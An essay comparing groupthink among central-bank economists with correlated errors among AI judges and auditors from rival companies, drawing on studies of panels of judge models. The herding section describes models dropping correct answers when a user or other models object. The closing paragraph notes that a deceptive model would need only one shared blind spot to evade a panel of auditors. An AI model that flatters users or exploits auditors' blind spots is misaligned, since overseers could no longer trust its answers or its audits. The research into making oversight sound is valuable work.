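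### What the Bank of England changed

In his review, Bernanke judged that unusually large errors had probably been inevitable, and he saw little reason to single the Bank out. Central banks around the world had made similar errors, which he took as a sign that global shocks mattered more than local failings. He recognised that weaknesses shared by central banks could also explain the similarity. The comparison can therefore show that the Bank forecast no worse than its peers, but not whether they forecast well.

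He criticised the Bank's tools more harshly, saying that some of its software was out of date and that its main model, COMPASS, had significant shortcomings. Staff spent so much time producing the next forecast that they had little left to find out why the last one had failed. They usually made small changes to the previous forecast and used their judgement to cover up problems with the models, which could hide changes in the economy.

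Several of his 12 recommendations address the beliefs behind the 2021 forecasts. He told the Bank not to assume that long-term expectations always stay anchored, to allow for wages rising to catch up with prices, and to study its errors regularly. He also wanted it to rely less on a single central forecast and to publish alternative scenarios, including some that show what would happen if its main assumptions were wrong. The Bank of England (2024) promised to act on all 12. Aikman and Barwell (2026), who collected the reactions of economists who follow the Bank, report much discussion of what he left out, such as whether the MPC should publish its preferred path for interest rates.

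By January 2026 the Bank of England had improved how its main model handles energy, built a new model of global export prices and begun to use Blanchard and Bernanke's model as a check on its inflation forecasts. It also published its first regular evaluation of its errors, along with the code, so that outsiders can repeat the analysis. Its central forecast used to represent the MPC's best collective judgement, but in February the Bank's *Monetary Policy Report* (2026) described it as a reasonable baseline for the majority of members.

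The war in Iran soon caused another energy shock, which tested the new approach. In response, the Bank published three scenarios in April 2026 instead of a single forecast (Reuters, 2026). In the mildest, inflation peaks at a little over 3.5% at the end of the year and then falls below 2%, with no second round of wage and price rises. The MPC voted 8–1 to leave interest rates at 3.75%, and the dissenter wanted to raise them.

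Scenarios can expose a shared assumption if at least one of them drops it. A scenario in which high inflation feeds into wages would have done this in 2021. But scenarios also make a forecaster harder to hold to account. Unless the Bank says how likely each scenario is, evaluators cannot later calculate how wrong the Bank was.

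## Who checks central banks

Many countries have made their central banks independent, so that politicians cannot cut interest rates to create a boom before an election and leave the inflation to their successors. Ministers therefore have little power to overrule a central bank that is making a mistake. Criticism has to come from people who understand monetary policy well, and most of them are monetary economists.

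Several groups check central banks. Academic economists assess past policy, usually years later. Former officials write reviews, as Ben Bernanke did for the Bank of England. Economists at banks and investment firms comment on every decision, but their clients mainly want to know what the central bank will do next, not what it should do. Shadow committees, which are unofficial panels, meet regularly and publish their own advice on interest rates. Parliamentary committees can summon a governor, but few of their members are economists, so they depend on advisers and witnesses from the other groups. For example, the House of Lords committee that examined the Bank of England heard from a former member of the Bank's Monetary Policy Committee (MPC).

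### The Federal Reserve as employer and publisher

The Federal Reserve pays for much of the research that outsiders would use to judge it. White (2005), in *The Federal Reserve System's Influence on Research in Monetary Economics*, counted about 495 full-time economists on its staff in 2002. Another 132 academics worked for the Fed as visiting scholars or consultants. White estimated that the top 50 US economics departments had about 390 specialists in macroeconomics, money and banking. About 74% of the articles on monetary policy that US-based economists published in US journals either appeared in the Fed's own periodicals or had a Fed economist as an author.

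White also looked at two leading academic journals. The table covers articles by US-based economists from 1998 to 2002. A "tie" includes past jobs and visits.

| Journal | Articles with a current Fed author | Articles with any Fed tie | Editors with a Fed tie |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Journal of Monetary Economics* | Just over 30% | Just over 80% | 9 of 11 |
| *Journal of Money, Credit and Banking* | 39% | 75% | 40 of 46 |

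The 74% figure overstates the Fed's role in academic debate, because staff economists write most of the Fed's own periodicals. Many of the ties are also loose, since visiting scholars commonly stay for only a week. *The insiders-only world of the Federal Reserve*, by Marx, repeats a 2009 count in which economists with ties to the Fed held 84 of 190 editorial positions at a larger group of journals. The overlap may exist because the Fed and the journals both recruit the most productive monetary economists.

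Some evidence suggests that the Fed influences what economists write. Staff in Washington review every article before it appears in a Fed periodical. A well-known academic told White that the reviewers had deleted a passage he wrote because it criticised Fed policy from fifty years earlier. In five years of these periodicals, White found twelve articles in favour of letting policymakers use their judgement and six in favour of binding rules. None proposed abolishing or even restructuring the Fed.

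White is a prominent advocate of free banking, in which private banks issue competing currencies without a central bank, so some of the research he found missing was the kind he does himself. He admits that nobody can know what the same economists would have written without the Fed's money. He published his criticism even though the Atlanta Fed had supported him as a visiting scholar.

### How central banks and universities came to share methods

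Central banks have become much more involved in research since the 1980s. Goutsmedt, Sergi and Acosta, in *Economists, Economic Knowledge, and Central Banks*, cite a study of academic journals in which 42.2% of articles from 2006 to 2015 had at least one author at a central bank, up from 14.7% in 1976 to 1985. According to the same study, the Fed had 808 research economists in 2017.

Goutsmedt and his co-authors argue that central bankers and academic macroeconomists developed a common way of thinking in the 1990s. In this view, shocks push the economy away from its long-run trend, and the central bank keeps inflation steady largely by persuading people that it will do so. Some economists worked in both central banking and academia. Marvin Goodfriend and Robert King, who popularized the name "new neoclassical synthesis" for the academic version, had links to the University of Virginia and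 the Richmond Fed.

From the mid-2000s, central banks built the synthesis into DSGE models, which Lari says dominated macroeconomics before the financial crisis. Economists at central banks and universities solve these models with the same program, Dynare. Norway's central bank paid for an important extension, and several other central banks helped fund the program. A professor who checks a central bank's model with the same methods can find mistakes in the calculations but may not notice what the model leaves out.

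Goutsmedt and his co-authors overstate how far central banks dominate research on DSGE models. They write that more than 2,600 articles on these models came overwhelmingly from authors affiliated with central banks. Yet the eight central-banking institutions on their list of the most common affiliations account for at most 434 of the articles, or about 17%.

### Central banks' estimates of their own success

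Central-bank economists and academics have both studied bond purchases, so their research can be compared directly. When short-term interest rates approached zero after the 2008 crisis, central banks created money to buy bonds and so support spending and prices, a policy known as quantitative easing (QE). A policymaker recalled that Bank of England officials put the plan together in about three days. Goutsmedt and colleagues report that the Bank's economists produced a rationale and an assessment afterwards.

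*Fifty shades of QE* (Fabo, Jančoková and colleagues, 2021) reviewed 54 studies of the effects of quantitative easing in the United States, Britain and the euro area. Of the 116 authors, 60% worked mainly for central banks. On average, the studies found that asset purchases worth 1% of a country's annual output raised its output by 0.24% at the peak. After adjustment for other differences between the papers, estimates were 0.15 percentage points higher in those written entirely by central-bank economists than in those written entirely by academics. For prices, the gap was 0.20 points, slightly more than the average effect of 0.19%. All the central-bank papers found a statistically significant effect on output, compared with half of the academic ones.

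Central-bank economists who found that quantitative easing (QE) had larger effects on output also had better careers. When an author's estimate was one standard deviation higher, their next career move was about half a rank better, with one rank being, for example, the step from economist to senior economist. In a survey of 24 central banks, 38% said managers always reviewed research papers before release. At Germany's Bundesbank, whose leaders had criticised QE, researchers found smaller effects on output than academics did, although the evidence is statistically weak.

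These patterns do not prove that anyone distorted the results. As Fabo and his co-authors acknowledge, economists who believe in policy intervention may be more likely to join a central bank, and would judge it more favourably without any pressure. Academics have incentives of their own, because journals prefer striking results. The study found no sign that authors judged their own bank's purchases more favourably than those of other banks, but this was a weak test because few papers covered more than one country.

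Two former Bank of England economists, Weale and Wieladek (2023), disputed the main finding in *Fifty Shades of QE Revisited*. They pointed out that a few very large estimates, all from papers with central-bank authors, strongly influenced the averages. When they used two methods that give such outliers less weight, the gap for output fell from 0.15 points to 0.04 or zero, and the gap for prices from 0.20 to 0.07 or 0.04. None of these smaller gaps was statistically significant. They write that the finding about careers holds up.

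In *Fifty Shades of QE*, Fabo, Jancokova and colleagues (2023) replied to an earlier version by defending the outliers as respectable and influential work. The five papers with the largest peak effects on output had been cited well over 200 times on average, and one was by Weale and Wieladek themselves. A new analysis compared the low, middle and high estimates separately and found a positive gap at 151 of 152 points. This is weaker evidence than the count suggests, because most of the gaps were not significant and neighbouring points use almost the same data.

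The two sides are partly answering different questions. A typical central-bank paper may be only slightly more favourable than a typical academic one, but central bankers and journalists have often quoted the papers with large estimates. The public may therefore have heard a more favourable account than the typical paper gives.

If central-bank economists lean towards approval, their praise is weaker evidence than an outsider's, but their criticism is stronger. Suppose half of all policies work. An independent judge approves 80% of those that work and 20% of those that don't. A judge with ties to the central bank approves 95% of those that work and 60% of those that don't.

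| Judge | Chance that the policy works if the judge approves | Chance that it works if the judge disapproves |
|---|---|---|
| Independent | 80% | 20% |
| With ties | 61% | 11% |

The criticism of the Fed by Donald Kohn, its former vice-chair, therefore deserves particular attention, unless it stems from an old grievance. For the same reason, the European Central Bank deserves credit for publishing the 2021 study of QE research in its own working paper series. One of the study's authors worked at the bank.

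### Shared training and its advantages

Central-bank economists and academics also have similar educations. Of the researchers who wrote the QE studies, 89% had a doctorate, often from a prestigious American or British university. A doctorate in economics is now the norm for research jobs at central banks, according to Goutsmedt and his co-authors. Some governors come from the same departments. Ben Bernanke, Mario Draghi of the European Central Bank and Philip Lowe of Australia's central bank all earned doctorates at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology.

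But these three names are a selection, and other central bank leaders have had different backgrounds. When inflation rose in 2021, lawyers led both the Fed and the European Central Bank, and the Bank of England's governor, Andrew Bailey, had a doctorate in history. They still shared the error, perhaps because all three leaders relied on economists' forecasts.

Shared training also has advantages. People who check central banks need to know, for example, how to separate the effect of bond purchases from the effect of the crisis that led to them, and few people learn this outside economics departments and central banks. Agreement may also reflect what economists have learned. Milton Friedman argued in the 1960s that a central bank cannot keep unemployment permanently low by accepting higher inflation. This challenged the prevailing view at the time, but by the 1990s it was part of the common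 approach.

Friedman was a leading academic, so his success does not show that someone outside the profession would get a hearing. That success also took about 25 years, and central banks accepted the idea only after other economists had fitted it into their own theories.

### What dissenting votes reveal

Votes are the most visible sign of disagreement inside a central bank. Lacker found that dissents at the Fed had become rarer under Jerome Powell. He also reports that members of its board in Washington dissented 63 times in the 1980s but four times between 1990 and early 2024. Presidents of the regional Federal Reserve Banks cast most of the other dissenting votes.

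Lacker thinks the presidents' backgrounds may explain part of the recent decline. In 2009, just over half of them had published several academic papers on monetary economics or macroeconomics. All but two of these presidents had left by late 2021, and nobody appointed after 2011 had a similar record. He argues that such experience gives people the confidence to challenge the majority. If he is right, replacing monetary economists with people from other fields could make a committee more varied in background but more dependent on its staff. He concedes that some frequent dissenters, such as Thomas Hoenig of the Kansas City Fed, were not academic researchers.

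A dissenter is not necessarily right. In the summer of 2008, two members of the Bank of England's MPC dissented in opposite directions. David Blanchflower, a labour economist, wanted to cut interest rates, while Tim Besley, who later helped write the letter to the Queen, wanted to raise them.

Blanchflower had warned in April that Britain was starting to look like the United States, which he believed was already in recession. *Robust Design Principles for Monetary Policy Committees* (Archer and Levin, 2018) reports that no other MPC member publicly supported or answered his analysis. The MPC cut rates sharply that autumn, after the crisis had spread around the world. Blanchflower's later warnings were less accurate. In 2009 he said that early cuts in public spending could push unemployment to four or five million, but it peaked at about 2.7 million.

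### Shadow committees and their record

The economists Karl Brunner and Allan Meltzer founded the US Shadow Open Market Committee in 1973 to criticise the Fed from a monetarist point of view. White reports that Friedman valued the committee because the Fed employed so many monetary economists that ambitious ones were reluctant to criticise it. Tim Congdon set up a British equivalent in 1997, and the Institute of Economic Affairs, a free-market think tank, became its host.

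The economists on both committees put more weight on the money supply than most officials did. Members could disagree about the right interest rate, but people who share a theory are likely to make the same mistakes, so a committee of them may add little more than one opinion. That opinion can still be valuable if its errors are mostly different from the central bank's.

The American committee is also less separate from the Fed than its name suggests. In 2005, two former members were president and research director of the St Louis Fed, but White found that the bank's staff no longer produced distinctly monetarist research. The president, William Poole, was the policymaker who suggested that year that property might be too cheap. Charles Plosser, another former member, became president of the Philadelphia Fed and voted with everyone else to leave interest rates unchanged the day after Lehman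 failed. Lacker moved from the Richmond Fed to the shadow committee.

The Shadow Open Market Committee's record is mixed. In the 1970s its members urged the Fed to slow the growth of money, and inflation reached double digits. But in the early 1980s the link between money and inflation became unstable, and in 1982 the Fed abandoned its target for money growth. In 2009 Meltzer warned that the Fed's response to the crisis would cause high inflation, but high inflation did not come for more than a decade. In October 2020 Plosser and another member, Mickey Levy, criticised the Fed's new strategy, months before inflation began to rise.

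In Britain, Congdon correctly predicted high inflation in 2022 or 2023, but the prediction was his own, so it does not test the committee. A fair score would count all the rate recommendations of both groups, including those that would have caused unnecessary unemployment.

### Kevin Warsh at the Federal Reserve

In 2026 Kevin Warsh, a prominent critic of the Fed, became its chair after President Trump nominated him. The Daily Economy's *The Fed Has a Groupthink Problem. Warsh Can Fix It* welcomed the choice because his views differed from those of most people at the Fed. Its author had studied policymakers' growth forecasts from 1992 to 2016. These forecasts mostly stayed close to the staff's, but they were more accurate when policymakers' views varied more.

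Policymakers may stay close to the staff's forecasts because they have no better ones. The article rejects this explanation by pointing to the staff's failures in 2008 and 2021. But most private forecasters failed in those years too, so the staff's failures do not show that better forecasts were available.

Warsh is also only partly an outsider. He trained as a lawyer and worked in investment banking, but he was a Fed governor from 2006 to 2011 and never dissented. On 16 September 2008 he too voted to leave interest rates unchanged.

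The main argument against seeing Warsh as an independent critic is political. He had spent years criticising the Fed's policy as too loose, but in 2025, when he was a candidate for the chair and Trump had demanded lower interest rates, he called for cuts. He did argue on economic grounds that the Fed could lower rates if it also reduced its bond holdings.

Warsh had called for a "good family fight" at the Fed. By his second meeting, in July 2026, he had faced more early dissents than any new chair since 1970 (Burns, 2026, *Early dissents versus Fed chief Warsh are the most since 1970*). In October, six days before the midterm elections, the committee left its main interest rate at 3.75% to 4%. Lisa Cook, a governor, and Beth Hammack, the president of the Cleveland Fed, voted to raise it (Gioino, 2026, *For the first time since 1992, a Fed governor and president dissented*). Trump was trying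 to dismiss Cook, and officials had signalled that they might raise rates again by the end of the year (Irwin, 2026, *Fed leaves rates steady as governor Lisa Cook dissents*).

The rate was a quarter of a point higher than at the end of 2025, so Warsh had not delivered the cuts Trump wanted. But the decision to wait in October has two possible explanations. Warsh said the "monetary medicine" was starting to work, which would be a sound reason to pause, but a chair who wanted to avoid a rate rise just before an election might have said the same. The committee's minutes showed broad support for further increases, according to EconoTimes' *Fed Debate Widens as Warsh Rejects Routine Forward Guidance* (2026).

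The dissents also do not show whether Warsh is judging independently. Members may have disagreed with him because he brought a new view, because the economy was hard to read, or because they wanted to show their independence from the president. His errors over several years would be better evidence. If he is judging independently, he should sometimes set rates too high and sometimes too low, whereas political pressure would make him err mostly in the direction the White House prefers.

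Warsh rejects the routine use of forward guidance, in which a central bank signals its future decisions. This part of his criticism addresses a known weakness, since Eggertsson and Kohn partly blamed a promise of this kind for the Fed's slow response to inflation in 2021. With fewer signals, private forecasters would have less official opinion to copy, although they might make larger errors about interest rates.

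### Designing a committee that can disagree

Archer and Levin propose eleven principles for committees that set interest rates. They want to protect members from politicians without leaving them isolated from criticism. Members should have varied education and experience, and a substantial share should not be full-time employees of the central bank. Each should serve a single long term, explain their own votes in public, and lose office only for misconduct or very poor performance. Voting rules should limit the power of any one person, and outsiders should regularly review the committee's strategy.

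Politicians would set broad goals in law and approve the committee's framework about every five years, but leave individual decisions to the committee. Archer and Levin think this open role would reduce the temptation to apply pressure in private. Fed governors already serve staggered 14-year terms and can be dismissed only for cause, but the chair serves for four years and needs the president's support to stay on.

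The evidence for these principles comes from case studies. Archer and Levin show that legal protection alone is not enough to keep a central bank independent. Venezuela made its central bank independent in 1992, but in 1994 the government pressed it to pay for a bank rescue, and its head resigned. In the United States, presidents pushed the Fed to keep interest rates low in the 1960s and 1970s despite its legal protections.

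Their main example of groupthink is the Fed's meeting of 16 September 2008. The transcript records laughter 22 times, and nobody dissented. The staff's calculations implied roughly a 2% chance that unemployment would be above 7% at the end of 2009, but it reached about 10%. The calculations used a model that left out banks and assumed shocks like those of two unusually calm decades, so even a committee that argued more would have started from a badly misleading forecast.

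The Bank of England is a harder case for the proposals because by 2008 it already had four outside members, individual votes and published minutes. Archer and Levin blame its culture, saying that the governor dominated the Bank and staff had little reason to challenge him. That is plausible, but part of their evidence comes from Blanchflower, who had lost the argument at the time and was Levin's colleague at Dartmouth College. They also chose cases in which something had gone wrong. A test of whether their principles improve decisions would have to compare many committees that follow them to different degrees, including those that avoided serious mistakes.

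The proposal for outside reviews also depends on who carries them out. The Bank of England commissioned reviews from David Stockton in 2012, Warsh in 2014 and Bernanke in 2024. All three had worked at the Federal Reserve and attended its meeting of 16 September 2008.

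## AI judges from rival companies

AI companies use language models to check the work of other language models. An AI judge may decide which of two answers is better, and that decision may help train a new model. An AI auditor may look for false claims, security flaws or signs of deception. Any one checker can be wrong, so developers often ask several and act only when most agree. Checkers from competing companies seem especially reassuring, because the companies have no reason to cover up each other's mistakes.

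The experience of economists suggests caution about relying on agreement among AI judges from rival companies. Forecasters at rival banks made similar errors partly because they had learned similar theories and relied on the same data. AI companies likewise train their models on much of the same public text, refine them by similar methods and compare them on the same published tests. If the models end up with the same blind spots, approval by models from five companies may be little more informative than approval by a model from one. The value of the additional approvals depends on how closely the models' errors are correlated, which several researchers have measured.

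### Nine judges worth two

In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) tested nine models from seven developers: OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, Meta's Llama 4 Maverick and Llama 4 Scout, Alibaba's Qwen3-32B, Mistral Large 3 and DeepSeek-V3. In the main test, each model read 1,000 pairs of sentences and decided whether the first implied the second, contradicted it or did neither. A hundred people had already judged each pair, and Kohli treated their most common answer as correct.

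The nine judges were wrong on 28% to 36% of the items, and their errors had an average pairwise correlation of 0.39. They are equivalent to 2.18 independent judges under the formula for the effective number of experts. Adding more judges of the same kind could never raise that number above about 2.6.

All nine models were wrong on 51 items. If their errors had been independent, that would have happened on fewer than one. The models were unanimous on 319 items and wrong on 9.1% of those, compared with about 0.02% if their errors had been independent. Unanimous verdicts were still more reliable than split ones, where the majority was wrong 37% of the time.

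Choosing judges from different companies helped very little. The correlation between models averaged 0.39 for pairs from different companies and 0.44 for the two same-company pairs, one from OpenAI and one from Meta. The three most correlated pairs each combined models from different companies: Claude and Gemini (0.60), GPT-4o and Claude (0.59), and Mistral and DeepSeek (0.56). When Kohli kept only the most accurate model from each developer, the remaining seven were equivalent to 1.93 independent judges.

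The panel's majority vote was right on 72.0% of the items, and the best single model on 71.8%. On two further sets of 1,000 items, the best model beat the majority by 6.5 and 2.5 percentage points, but identifying the best model requires knowing the correct answers. Kohli also tried more sophisticated ways of counting votes, such as giving more weight to more accurate judges. The reliable methods closed at most 11% of the gap between the panel's accuracy and what independent judges would have achieved. Rewording the question made almost no difference, and asking the models to reason step by step raised the correlation to 0.46.

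Kohli's method treats the human majority as correct, which is a problem because many of the sentences are ambiguous. If 55 people out of 100 read a sentence one way and all nine models read it the other way, the method counts nine shared errors, although the models' reading may be reasonable. But ambiguity can't explain most of the result. The effective number was still only 2.67 on the 179 items where at least 80% of people agreed. It was 1.99 on a different test, in which the judges picked the better of two answers and the correct choice was fixed in advance.

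Kohli estimates that ten people from the same group would be worth between 4.0 and 5.8 independent judges. This comparison favours the people, because if most of the hundred people in the group misread a sentence, their answer is treated as correct and their shared mistake isn't counted.

### Agreement on wrong answers

Larger collections of models show the same tendency. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, studied more than 350 models, most of them through their answers to multiple-choice questions. In one set of 71 models, two models that both got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time. Each question had three wrong options, so random choice would have produced 33% agreement. In another set of 349 models, where most questions had ten options, agreement was 42%, compared with 13% for random choice.

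Random choice is a weak baseline for agreement on wrong answers, because some wrong answers are much more tempting than others. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a legal question wrong picked the same wrong option 87% of the time, often one that looked attractive. Human students might do the same. But a judge that makes the same mistake as the other models cannot catch it, whatever the reason. On 98.4% of the questions, at least one of the study's 15 models answered correctly, but the majority was right on only 84.3%, compared with 90.5% for the best single model.

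Kim and colleagues found that models shared more errors if they came from the same company or had the same basic design. More accurate models also shared more errors, even when they came from different companies and had different designs. In an extreme case, a Google model and one from the company Writer gave the same wrong answer to 99.87% of the questions that both missed, so hiring both as independent auditors would have produced practically the same opinion twice. The researchers knew of no public statement linking the two models.

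Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, developed a measure of similarity that allows for accuracy. Two very accurate models will agree on most questions simply because both are right, so the measure subtracts the agreement that one would expect by chance:

similarity = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

Suppose two models each answer 80% of four-option questions correctly. If their errors were unrelated, both would be right on 64% of the questions and both would choose the same wrong answer on about 1.3%, so they would agree on about 65.3% by chance. If they actually agree on 80%, their similarity is (80 − 65.3)/(100 − 65.3), or 0.42. A similarity of zero means they are no more alike than independent models of the same accuracy. The full version of the measure uses the probability each model assigns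 to every option, not just its final choice.

Goel and colleagues then had nine models judge written answers from 39 models without seeing the correct answers. Every judge gave higher scores to models similar to itself, even after the researchers allowed for differences in accuracy. For example, a large Qwen model accepted 71% of the answers from a smaller Qwen model but only 67% of those from a Llama model. On the multiple-choice version of the test, the Llama model had scored 51% and the smaller Qwen model 41%.

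Shared errors alone can produce this bias. A judge marks a wrong answer as correct if it would have given the same answer itself. Kim and colleagues found that judges overrated models weaker than themselves for this reason. The judges also underrated stronger models, because a judge that has the wrong answer will reject the right one. An auditor weaker than the model it checks may therefore report faults that don't exist, as well as miss real ones.

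### Whether better models are more alike

If errors become more alike as models improve, AI auditors will become less independent just as people start to rely on them more. Goel and colleagues sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model with those from other developers in the same group. Models in the more accurate groups made mistakes that were more alike.

*Agreement Overstates Evidence* covers the newest models in any of these studies: OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 and xAI's Grok 4.5. Companies have since released stronger ones. On 400 pairs of answers, these three judges picked the better answer 92% of the time on average, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56, which makes them equivalent to 1.41 independent judges. Five small models that anyone can download were right 66% of the time, with an error correlation of 0.20. On 300 pairs from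 a safety dataset, the three leading models were right 71% of the time and were equivalent to 1.37 independent judges.

Wrong answer keys could account for part of this difference. Suppose that 4% of the pairs have the wrong answer marked as better, and that each judge independently errs on 4% of pairs. On the mislabelled pairs, nearly all the judges will pick the better answer, which will count as a shared error. Each judge will appear to be right about 92% of the time, and the judges' apparent errors will have a correlation of 0.46. If the judges err on 34% of pairs instead, the same faulty labels produce a correlation of only 0.02. Faulty labels can therefore make accurate models look much more alike than weak ones, even when all of them err independently.

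Nobody knows how many labels in these tests are wrong. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* reports that random labelling errors hardly changed its results, but it checked this on a panel of weaker models, where one would expect little effect. Wrong labels could also have distorted the trend that Goel and colleagues found. *Response drift across frontier large language models* (2026) reports a contrary result. Over 62 tasks, and with a different measure of error, it found a correlation of only 0.12 between the two best models, Claude and Gemini, and an average of 0.90 among the weaker ones.

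A program can check answers to mathematics problems against the correct ones, so testing models on them requires neither human opinion nor AI judges. In *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, Chen (2026) gave such problems to 67 models, including GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, from 21 developers. All 67 failed on the same 17 of 330 problems (5.2%). Chen had calculated from the correlations between pairs of models that all of them should fail together on only about 2%.

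Correlations between pairs of judges don't determine how often the whole group fails together. If three judges are each wrong half the time and the errors of every pair are uncorrelated, all three might never be wrong together, or they might be wrong together a quarter of the time.

Seventeen is a small number of problems, however, and all 67 models would also appear to fail a problem if its official answer were wrong or if the marking program rejected correct answers because of their format. Chen had to re-mark the whole study after discovering that an earlier program had misjudged one model's accuracy by 26 percentage points.

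Models also give similar answers when there is no correct one. Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Hivemind*, gave 25 models 100 open-ended requests, such as writing a metaphor about time. On a scale where identical meanings score 100%, answers from different models had an average similarity of 71% to 82%. But Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, showed that two answers to the same request typically score about 70% even when they express quite different ideas. Very similar pairs were still two to three times as common in the original study as among answers expressing quite different ideas, so some of the effect remains. Neither team compared the models with people given the same requests.

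In the newer study, 80% of the metaphors compared time to a river. The comparison is unoriginal but not wrong, so it is little evidence of whether the models would miss the same fault in an audit.

### AI models and economists compared

Kohli's nine judges were equivalent to 2.2 independent ones, and forty SPF forecasters to only 1.2 to 1.5, but the two figures measure different things, so they don't show that the judges are more independent than economists. Part of the correlation between economists' errors comes from unforeseeable common shocks such as the pandemic. Kohli's judges had all the information they needed, so their shared errors come from blind spots or from doubtful labels.

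The calculations also differ, because the economists' figure includes shared bias while Kohli's leaves out each judge's average error rate. Judges vote instead of averaging their answers, so their effective number doesn't determine how often the majority will be right.

Forecasts by AI models allow a fairer comparison with economists. Spiro (2026), in *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, asked GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro for the probability of 568 events whose outcomes were already known, taken from the forecasting website Metaculus. The models' errors had an average correlation of 0.77, so the three were equivalent to about 1.2 independent forecasters. With the correlations estimated for SPF forecasts two quarters ahead, three economists would be equivalent to 1.1 independent forecasters for growth and 1.3 for inflation.

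| Study | Models | Task | Error correlation | Effective number |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kohli | 9 | Relating two sentences | 0.39 | 2.2 |
| Kohli | 9 | Picking the better answer | 0.44 | 2.0 |
| Chen | 15 | Mixed exam questions | 0.46 | 2.0 |
| *Agreement Overstates Evidence* | 3 | Picking the better answer | 0.56 | 1.4 |
| Spiro | 3 | Forecasting events | 0.77 | 1.2 |

The effective numbers for Chen and Spiro come from applying the formula to their correlations.

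Spiro's conclusion that the three models are a single oracle with noise is too strong. He measures error as the stated probability minus the outcome, which is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Suppose every event has a 30% chance of happening, and two forecasters estimate this chance with independent errors of about ten percentage points. When an event happens, both are about 70 points too low, and when it doesn't, both are about 30 points too high. By this measure, their errors have a correlation of 0.95 even though they work independently, because the uncertain outcome acts as a common shock, much as it does for economists.

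The models may also have seen some of the outcomes in their training data. Spiro flagged 27% of the questions as suspicious, but the correlation hardly changed when he removed them. All three models tended to overestimate how likely events were, which is better evidence of a common mistake because unpredictable outcomes can't explain a tendency that persists over hundreds of questions.

### Herding without careers

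An AI model has no job or reputation to lose, so Scharfstein and Stein's explanation of herding doesn't apply to it directly, but its training can produce similar behaviour. Companies often train models on the preferences of people who compare answers, and those people tend to favour answers that agree with them. *LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades* (2026) reviews experiments in which models gave up correct answers after a user objected. Models also shifted towards other models' answers, especially when they were uncertain or the others were unanimous and sounded confident. In one experiment all eleven models conformed, though the larger ones conformed less.

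Researchers have tried to counter this by telling models that only correct answers would earn points. In *Talk Isn't Always Cheap* (2025), this instruction did not reduce how often models in a debate switched from a right answer to a wrong one. *The Cost of Consensus* (2026) also found that exchanging answers could make models' reasoning worse.

These results give a good reason to question AI auditors separately, which is much easier than isolating economists. A tester can keep each auditor from seeing the others' reports and ask each one the same question many times. But Kohli's nine models had already answered separately, so copying can't explain their correlation of 0.39.

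Some copying may have happened earlier, during training. Developers can train a new model on the output of an existing one, a method called distillation, and text written by AI models is now common on the web. *Three Ceilings* (2026) cites an audit by Kuai and colleagues, who attribute links between models from different developers to distillation, shared training text and similar refinement methods. They also found that judges were more likely to approve too much when they depended more strongly on the model they were judging. Economists also learn from each other, but readers can usually find out where an economist studied, while companies often keep the details of their training data secret.

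Researchers have not established how much each of these causes contributes. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* describes an attempt to test one of them by giving three small models extra training as judges. The correlation between their errors fell slightly, from 0.17 to 0.15. The training was brief and the models were small, so the result doesn't rule out a larger effect in commercial models.

The small number of AI companies is another weakness. If three companies supplied most auditors, a mistake in one company's training could affect thousands of audits at once. More companies would make such failures less widespread, but would not by themselves make a panel much more independent, since Kohli's results suggest a limit of about 2.6 no matter how many similar judges one adds.

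It may be possible to choose judges for their independence instead. In *Diversity is the Strength of the AI Crowd*, Aitchison, Jeen and colleagues (2026) looked for the best way to combine five AI forecasts on 113 events. Most leading models made very similar predictions. Grok 4 was only the third most accurate, but leaving it out reduced the combined forecast's score more than leaving out any other model, because its predictions were the most distinctive. The second most valuable model was one the researchers had trained for forecasting. The researchers give no margins of error, and the differences in score were small.

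Adding weak judges to strong ones also makes a panel more independent, but the weak judges make many more mistakes, as did the SPF's most independent inflation forecaster. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, adding five small models to six leading ones doubled the effective number of judges on the main test, from 1.9 to 3.8. The majority's accuracy rose only from 90.0% to 91.5%, while the panel of just GPT, Claude and Grok reached 93.3%.

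### Planting errors to test the judges

A tester can plant errors and count how many AI auditors find, but can't create a recession to see which economists notice it. In *JuryProbe*, Zhou and Lin (2026) took true statements and changed a number or a name in each, then asked three small models, from Meta, Alibaba and Google, whether the statements were true.

The models often missed the same errors. All three accepted a statement with a false number about three times as often as they would have if their mistakes had been independent, and a statement with a false name 18 times as often. A common safeguard, calling in a human whenever the judges disagree, would not have caught any of these cases because the judges agreed.

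Zhou and Lin then gave the same three models a reliable source text to compare with each statement, and the number of false statements that all three accepted fell to zero. The models no longer had to rely on what they had learned in training, though they were otherwise no more independent of one another. In practice someone has to find the right source first. When Zhou and Lin used an ordinary search method to find sources, the models still accepted fewer false statements, but they also rejected more true ones.

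Planted errors also provide a better answer key than human opinion, since the tester knows exactly what is wrong. But testers can only plant faults they have thought of. If they share a blind spot with the models, the auditors may find every planted fault and still miss the ones that matter.

### From test questions to audits

Most of this evidence comes from short questions with a fixed set of answers. An audit may take days, and the auditor has to decide what to look for, run tests and interpret the results. Correlations measured on short questions may not carry over to audits, and there are reasons to expect either higher or lower correlations there.

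Two models that would give the same wrong answer to a question might still find different faults in a program if they can choose which parts to inspect. On the other hand, removing the answer options from a question removes the chance of a lucky guess. When Chen asked a set of advanced science questions without options, every model failed the same 12.7% of them, although this time he had to use AI judges to mark the answers.

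Rating job applicants is closer to the judgement an audit requires. Kim and colleagues had 20 models rate how well CVs matched job descriptions and compared these ratings with their own. For pairs of models from different companies with average accuracy, the amounts by which they differed from the human ratings had a correlation of about 0.65. Some of this correlation may reflect the researchers' own tastes, since an unusual human rating would make all the models look wrong at once.

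None of these studies includes a model that is trying to deceive its auditors. Such a model would make shared blind spots more dangerous, because it would need to find only one weakness to get past the whole panel. An economy doesn't hide its problems from forecasters on purpose, so the history of economic forecasting offers little guidance on this risk.

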